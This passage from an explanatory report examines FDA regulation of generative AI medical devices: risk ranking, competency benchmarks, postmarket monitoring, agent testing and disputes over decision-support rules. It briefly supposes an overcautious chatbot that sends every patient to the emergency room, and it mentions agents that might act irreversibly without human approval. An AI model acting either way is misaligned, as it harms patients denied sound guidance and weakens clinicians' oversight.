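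Advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash ranks near the bottom, while software that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke on its own ranks near the top. Software that prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat is just as independent but ranks lower, because a mistake would usually do less harm.

Advice alone can rank high. The FDA's examples include telling a patient whether to go to the emergency room for chest pain and how to adjust an insulin dose. Adding "talk to your doctor" does not make such advice less directive. Functions for patients may also rank higher than the same functions for clinicians, since patients are less able to recognize a mistake. The FDA would assess whole conversations, because a chat can move from general information to instructions. Excessive caution also counts as a failure, so a chatbot that sent everyone to the emergency room would not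 pass.

The ranking would affect how much evidence a company needs, but the law firm Covington's analysis, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), notes that the FDA does not explain how much evidence each position requires or how the positions correspond to Classes I, II and III. For example, adjusting insulin, as UpDoc does, ranks high on the FDA's grid, but the FDA cleared UpDoc as a Class II device without a clinical study. UpDoc's ranking might depend on whether the FDA considers the advice the patient receives or only the LLM's part in producing it.

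#### Testing a device like a clinician

The FDA is considering a "competency-based" approach for generative AI, similar to how medical schools and licensing boards assess doctors. These institutions cannot test a doctor on every case the doctor will meet, so they use exams, supervised practice and later reassessment.

The exam would consist of benchmarks for safety, clinical skill, reliability across situations and patient groups, and, where relevant, the ability to act independently. Testers would check whether the device recognizes emergencies, admits uncertainty, asks the right follow-up questions and calculates doses correctly. They would also repeat and rephrase questions, which matters more for an LLM than for a doctor. The company would have to test the finished product, not just the foundation model inside it.

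The FDA acknowledges that questions from public benchmarks may have been in the model's training data, so a high score may reflect memorization. Grading is also difficult when a question has several acceptable answers. The FDA suggests comparing the device with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with a median clinician. It also suggests that graders, including any LLM used as a grader, be independent of both the device company and the model's developer.

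Clinical confirmation would follow, using one or more of five methods:

- running the device on past patients' data;
- running it alongside real care while hiding its output from the people providing the care;
- having trained actors play patients;
- asking clinicians to judge its work on real cases;
- conducting a prospective study, in some cases a randomized trial.

Not every device would need a prospective study. Lenz, a device regulation specialist, considers these methods reasonable. But in *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026), Lenz argues that a company must define what its device should do before it can set a passing score, and that the FDA does not discuss how to do this for a product whose outputs vary.

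#### Less evidence before sale, more monitoring after

The most consequential proposal is that the FDA might accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks if the company monitors it more closely after sale. The company could repeat the benchmarks periodically, have independent clinicians review a sample of real outputs, and watch for performance drift. The FDA also asks whether other AI systems could do some of this supervision.

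Innolitics strongly favors this exchange, which its own representative proposed at the 2024 meeting. It argues that a study done before sale tests one version on one group of patients and can bankrupt a small company before it earns anything, while monitoring catches failures nobody could have predicted. Innolitics helps companies bring AI devices to market, so it has a commercial interest in the outcome, but its argument is somewhat persuasive for products whose foundation model may change.

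Repeated benchmarks suit that problem well because a company could run them every night and quickly notice if an update to the foundation model had made its device worse. Like the repeated tests in Paragon's plan, though, they would miss problems specific to one hospital's patients. Reviewing real outputs could reveal those problems, but it takes many cases. With an error rate of 4.8 percent, a sample of 3,000 reports like Kottler's gives a margin of error of about 0.8 percentage points. A more dangerous error that occurs once in 1,000 reports would appear only about three times in that sample.

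Lenz doubts that the FDA will accept postmarket data in place of some premarket certainty. The agency has offered to do so before, in guidance on other devices, but in Lenz's experience has been reluctant to follow through. Lenz also thinks the monitoring proposals may require new legal authority. If the FDA relaxed its premarket requirements before it had the power to enforce the monitoring, patients would bear the added risk.

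#### Foundation models and agents

The FDA suggests voluntary "master files" to help it learn more about the models inside devices. A foundation model's developer would give the agency confidential information such as the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures in health care and the developer's commitments to announce updates. With permission, a device company could then refer to the file without seeing its contents. The file would not authorize the model for any medical use.

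The FDA recognizes that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" this information. A developer that sells mainly to the general public may see little reason to share it with a few medical customers. The FDA therefore also asks how device companies could themselves detect and respond to updates. Covington mentions contracts and technical controls as possible methods.

The paper also discusses agentic systems, which plan and carry out tasks in several steps or use other software. An error in an early step can affect every later step. The proposed benchmarks would test whether an agent stays within safe limits, detects when a tool has failed, and stops for human approval before doing something irreversible. The FDA does not propose separate rules for agents, and Covington notes that some may not be devices.

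The paper does not say which other generative AI functions are devices either. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers also question the FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's work. A "competency" test makes this question harder to avoid, since states license doctors.

### The response

The FDA received more than 500 comments by the time of RAPS's *GenAI*, a news report that describes the advice as competing. Patients, health care providers and device companies all contributed, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

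The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports the two axes as a concept in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), but wants the FDA to refine them and to leave out software that does not meet the legal definition of a device. The Chamber's members include device makers, foundation model companies and health systems. It warns that a framework that is too strict or too loose could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. Innolitics, which also planned to comment, told device companies that if they answered only one question, it should be the one about exchanging premarket evidence for monitoring.

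According to the FDA minutes, doctors, patient advocates and hospital leaders had set out different priorities at the 2024 meeting. Frederick Chen of the American Medical Association (AMA) wanted developers to disclose their data sources, training methods and known biases. The AMA supported oversight before and after sale, and insisted that AI support clinical judgment rather than replace it. This position is hard to reconcile with a large reduction in premarket evidence.

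Robert Steinbrook of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, went further and argued that the FDA should presume some generative AI devices to be Class III, or create a stricter route for them. The FDA cleared UpDoc through a less strict route than he proposed. Grace Cordovano, a patient advocate, wanted patients to be able to see AI outputs that affect their care and to have a formal way to report errors.

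Christopher Longhurst of UC San Diego Health questioned whether the 510(k) route is adequate for AI, called for more FDA authority over postmarket surveillance, and thought hospitals should share responsibility for local testing. But committee member Thomas Maddox cautioned that heavy monitoring requirements could put AI out of reach of small and rural hospitals. The FDA's proposed exchange raises this problem because companies would save money on studies before sale, while some of the expense of monitoring could fall on hospitals that can least afford it.

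Reuter reports that the FDA plans to develop a policy on generative AI in devices, but Covington warns that formal policy could be months or years away. After its 2019 discussion paper on AI devices, the agency took years to issue important guidance. In the meantime, it made policy through individual decisions, authorizing the first change control plans in 2020, before Congress wrote them into law. UpDoc may become a similar precedent, but it would offer little help to a company whose LLM would make the clinical decision itself.

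## How was the article received, and did its agenda outlast its authors?

Early coverage disagreed about what the article meant. MedTech Dive emphasized the officials' warning that repeated evaluation might be more than any regulatory scheme could handle, and their call for industry to do more of the evaluation. MyPocketDoctor's *FDA tightens AI regulations to enhance patient safety while fostering healthcare innovation* (2024) announced stricter regulation in its headline, although the JAMA article changed no rules. Hogan Lovells presented the ten concepts as a list of concerns and suggested that the drug development examples in the article might show where the agency would focus next.

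Califf's remarks supported the first reading. At a health technology conference six days after publication, he said the FDA would probably have to be two to three times larger to monitor everything in AI (Southwick, 2024, *FDA commissioner talks about AI, drug shortages, and rethinking everything*). He described the agency as "sort of the referee" and industry as the first line of defense. He also said that the biggest use of AI in American health care seemed to be separating profitable patients from unprofitable ones. If he was right, some of the health systems he wanted to rely on to monitor AI had a financial reason to measure the wrong things.

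### The demand for clinical trials

In November 2024 Califf discussed the article on NPR (transcript in KBIA's *AI has been used in healthcare for decades now*). The host, Ayesha Rascoe, said some patient advocates wanted more regulation and asked whether decision-support products should go through clinical trials.

Califf, who used to run clinical trials, replied that he had "never seen a clinical trial" he "didn't like" and that the advocates were "onto something". But he thought AI differed from drugs because a drug stays the same while "the AI algorithms are changing every day". He said it was most important to make sure an algorithm was safe at the start and then monitor it. He did not say how much evidence a company should need before selling one.

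His reply overstated how much the products change. Companies generally have to keep an algorithm locked between authorized updates, so a trial of a sepsis alarm would not immediately go out of date. Monitoring can show that the alarm is still accurate, but unlike a trial, it can't show whether fewer patients die because a hospital uses it. An accurate alarm does little good if nurses have already noticed the same patients. Lunde's search found few studies of patient outcomes, which suggests that the advocates had a strong case.

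Rascoe also asked about an algorithm that uses billing records to predict how much care people will need. It might predict that poor patients need less care because they have received less in the past. Califf agreed that this could make existing inequities worse and said the FDA was "hyperaware" of the problem. Routine accuracy checks might not reveal it, because an algorithm that wrongly treats bills as a measure of need could still predict future bills very well.

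JAMA published the authors' reply to correspondence about patient perspectives on 20 February 2025.

### The dispute over decision support

That same month, Scott Gottlieb, who led the FDA from 2017 to 2019, objected in detail to the agency's approach to clinical decision support, which the officials had placed in the middle of their range of risk.

The 21st Century Cures Act exempts some of this software from the legal definition of a device. Broadly, the exemption covers software that lets clinicians review the basis for its recommendations and reject them. Under the policies of Gottlieb's time, a tool needed no FDA review if it explained its recommendations or gave information without explicitly recommending a treatment.

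In September 2022 the FDA narrowed its interpretation of the exemption. The new guidance addressed urgent situations that leave a clinician little time to think, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion and overlook evidence against it. Software that combined images, consultation reports and laboratory results could also count as a device, because a clinician might be unable to follow its reasoning. MedTech Dive reports that the guidance brought several tools for predicting sepsis or stroke under FDA oversight. By February 2023 an industry group had petitioned the agency to withdraw the guidance, according to RAPS.

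Gottlieb (2025), in *New FDA Policies Could Limit the Full Value of AI in Medicine*, argued that the most valuable medical AI would work inside a hospital's electronic record system and use all its data. Under the 2022 guidance, that ability could make the AI a medical device, and perhaps the whole record system too. Companies that sell record systems would rather leave such features out than face an expensive and uncertain review. Many had already limited their software for this reason, and hospitals bought the missing functions as separate products. Buying them separately was manageable for software that analyzed a scan or a laboratory result, but Gottlieb doubted that it would work for AI that needs the entire record.

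Gottlieb cited a study in which ChatGPT-4 reasoned better about clinical cases than the participating physicians did. Giving physicians access to the chatbot did not significantly improve their decisions. He thought this was partly because they had to open it separately from the patient's record.

Gottlieb wanted the FDA to regulate decision-support tools according to how they present their analysis to clinicians. Tools that add to a clinician's information, without diagnosing or treating on their own, would skip premarket review if they met FDA criteria for design and validation. The agency would then use evidence from everyday practice to check that the tools improved decisions.

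Some evidence suggests that the rules affect what companies build. *Comments to the Department of Health and Human Services*, from the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, describes developers removing urgent alerts and avoiding specific probabilities so that their software will not count as a device. Bipartisan Policy Center's *BPC Response HHS Health Sector AI RFI* (2026) adds that some manufacturers have abandoned promising tools because FDA authorization is expensive and complex, while others avoid explicit medical claims or present their products as wellness tools. Strict rules can therefore leave clinicians with weaker software and still fail to bring all risky software under review.

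The history of Epic's sepsis model is the best reply. According to MedTech Dive, the FDA finalized the 2022 guidance after scrutiny of this tool, which many hospitals had adopted despite its poor predictions. Clinicians' freedom to ignore its scores did not stop hospitals from adopting it. By contrast, the Sepsis ImmunoScore went through FDA review and must meet special controls both before and after sale.

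Gottlieb's description of future AI also weakens his case. He imagined tools so capable that "clinicians are likely to accept their analyses in full", but the exemption depends on clinicians making their own judgments. The JAMA officials, by contrast, thought opaque reasoning was a reason for closer regulation. The ChatGPT study might mean that physicians are poor judges of when to follow a chatbot. If so, a more convenient screen would not be enough. Gottlieb's plan also relies on evidence gathered after tools are sold, which Califf thought no American health system could yet produce for itself.

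Gottlieb has a financial interest in the field. MedTech Dive notes that he is a partner at the venture capital firm New Enterprise Associates, a board member of Tempus AI, and a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank.

#### The 2026 revision

Policy soon moved toward Gottlieb's position. In his first week back in office, President Donald Trump ordered agencies to revoke policies that were barriers to American AI innovation, and experts told MedTech Dive that the decision-support guidance might be among them. The FDA issued a revised version of the guidance on 6 January 2026.

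In *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now*, Goodman and Morgan (2026) wrote that the revision relaxed key device requirements, affecting many generative AI tools that suggest diagnoses. The two University of Maryland researchers wanted safety research to keep up with the faster deployment they expected. In 2024, by contrast, the FDA officials writing in JAMA thought many proposed uses of LLMs would require FDA oversight because they were intended for diagnosis, treatment or prevention, according to Hogan Lovells.

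The FDA relaxed these requirements even though Congress had not changed the exemption it wrote in 2016. Under the same law, the agency's policy has gone from permissive to strict to looser, and future leaders could tighten it again. A company planning a feature for a record system cannot be sure which interpretation will apply when the feature is ready.

#### Gottlieb's proposal for academic medical centers

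In his second proposal, published in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2026, Gottlieb argued that Congress should pass a law creating a specific framework for AI models that academic medical centers both develop and use. He argued that these models should neither go unregulated nor face the same rules as commercial devices. Three experts interviewed by RAPS supported the plan.

This is closer to the JAMA article, whose authors also thought that adapting regulation might require new legal powers. A center can more easily check a model it built itself, because the developers work near the clinicians and can access the patients' records. But academic centers also tend to have more specialists than other hospitals, and the proposal would do little for a small hospital that buys its sepsis alarm from a company. A model that works at the center where it was built could also fail elsewhere.

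### The JAMA Summit report

In October 2025, a year after the officials' article, JAMA published *AI, Health, and Health Care Today and Tomorrow*, a broader report on the same problems by Angus, Khera and colleagues. It reported on a 2024 meeting of more than 60 leaders from medicine, law, government and industry. Its authors included employees of Google, Microsoft, Apple and Epic.

Michelle Mello, a Stanford law professor, and her co-authors on a JAMA report agreed with the FDA officials that nobody can fully evaluate an AI tool until clinicians are using it, because its effects depend on the screen design, the users' training and the setting. They also wanted developers, regulators and health systems to share the work throughout a product's life, and quoted Califf's claim about health systems. Mello said hospitals were adopting AI "faster than they can realistically evaluate" it, according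 to Stanford Law School's *JAMA Report Co-Authored by Stanford Professor Michelle Mello Calls for Stronger Oversight*.

#### Measuring whether patients benefit

Angus and colleagues went further on what monitoring should measure. Various groups had proposed standards for checking whether a tool was safe and whether a hospital had followed the right procedures, but none of the standards included a method for determining whether patients did better, in different hospitals and over time. Angus and colleagues saw a tacit assumption that a tool's benefit either needed no proof or had been proved before sale.

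One method they recommended is a stepped wedge trial. A hospital with ten wards could switch on its sepsis alarm in two randomly chosen wards each month until all ten had it. Researchers could compare wards that had the alarm with those still waiting, and allow for unrelated changes over the same months. Every ward would eventually get the alarm, so the hospital could run the trial as part of a launch it had already planned. This would meet much of the advocates' demand for trials without delaying every product until a trial was complete.

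Such trials would still be difficult for rare conditions. The authors cite a study that had to enroll more than 400,000 people to test whether a smartwatch could detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. They concede that conventional randomized trials for every use of every tool would be impractical, and suggest building faster trials into electronic record systems.

#### Tools outside the FDA's reach

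The report also covers software that the FDA usually does not regulate, such as insurers' algorithms that may help decide whether to pay for a treatment and hospital scheduling software that may change how long a patient waits for surgery. Many physicians believe that insurers' AI is causing widespread harm through denials, but Angus and colleagues found no study of whether the software had changed denial rates. The FDA officials had warned in JAMA about AI that serves profit over health, but their agency reviews devices and can do little about an insurer's software.

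The report's four priorities are cooperation throughout a product's life, better measurement, national data infrastructure and incentives. It mentions new regulation mainly as one way to create those incentives, though Stanford Law School lists expanded FDA oversight among the report's key recommendations.

#### Data and money

For data, the authors pointed to Sentinel, an FDA-supported network that uses health records from many organizations to monitor the safety of medical products. A similar network for AI would also need to record how clinicians used each tool. Hospitals could contribute to a shared analysis while keeping their own data, which would avoid some of the legal agreements Califf had complained about.

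The authors also suggested federal money for hospitals. They noted that an earlier program spent $35 billion on electronic records and that more than 97 percent of health systems adopted them within a decade. That precedent is encouraging, but Califf still found hospitals' data too fragmented to follow patients from one hospital to another. A new program would have to pay for data sharing and staff to analyze the data, as well as software.

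Without such funding, the argument over who should do the work has continued. Vaidya (2026) reported in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups were lobbying the FDA in October 2026 to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices. The groups argued that the companies are best equipped to evaluate their products. A company does know its software best, but it needs a hospital's records to find out how the software performs there.

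#### Licensing AI like a clinician

Angus and colleagues raised the more radical possibility that states might one day license generative AI agents as "digital physicians". They reasoned that a system that can perform many clinical tasks does not fit well with rules based on a single intended use, and that in some ways it resembles a health professional.

The JAMA article has become a reference point in this debate. Rittenberg and Inouye (2025), in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, cited it alongside a paper that asks whether it is time to license AI as a medical practitioner. The FDA officials had not proposed licensing, but their call for special ways to assess LLMs was compatible with it. The competency tests in the agency's 2026 discussion paper draw on a similar comparison between AI and doctors.

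### New leadership at the FDA

Two of the article's three authors left the agency within months of its publication. Califf's term as commissioner ended when the Trump administration took office on 20 January 2025, and Tazbaz resigned on 31 January.

Califf did not change his position. In March 2025 he told POLITICO's Ruth Reader, in an interview reprinted in *makary likely on glide path to* (2025), that health systems should do most of the work of putting AI standards into practice, but would first have to build systems that "follow patients over time completely". He still saw a role for the FDA in overseeing the standards. As commissioner, he had repeatedly asked Congress to give the agency more power over AI.

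The FDA's leadership has changed several times since. Marty Makary, the first commissioner of Trump's second term, resigned in May 2026, and Kyle Diamantas became acting commissioner. The White House withdrew its next nominee, Heidi Overton, in November after support among Senate Republicans wavered, according to Scripps News' *White House pulls FDA nominee Heidi Overton after wavering support* (2026). Diamantas then resigned, effective 4 December. Bascom and Cooper report in *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner* (2026) that the government has chosen Sara Brenner, a physician, to replace him. Brenner is a former FDA official who has been advising Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., according to Scripps News' *RFK Jr. adviser Sara Brenner named acting FDA commissioner* (2026).

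The officials who work most closely on AI devices are lower in the agency's hierarchy. When the FDA released its discussion paper in August 2026, Michelle Tarver directed the device center, and Rick Abramson, a physician, held Tazbaz's old post at the Digital Health Center of Excellence. Their staff have continued work on much of the article's agenda, including the draft life cycle guidance and the search for ways to test LLMs.

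The 2024 article presented strong oversight as a way to preserve public trust, which it said was also good for industry. The FDA's announcement of the discussion paper still mentions patient safety and trust, but also ties the project to the administration's aim of using AI to bring medical products to market faster. Diamantas said the United States "must lead" in shaping how the technology is "developed and used safely and responsibly".

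The change in decision-support policy matters more than the change in tone. The FDA can require monitoring only for devices, so software it no longer treats as a device is exempt from monitoring requirements as well as premarket review.
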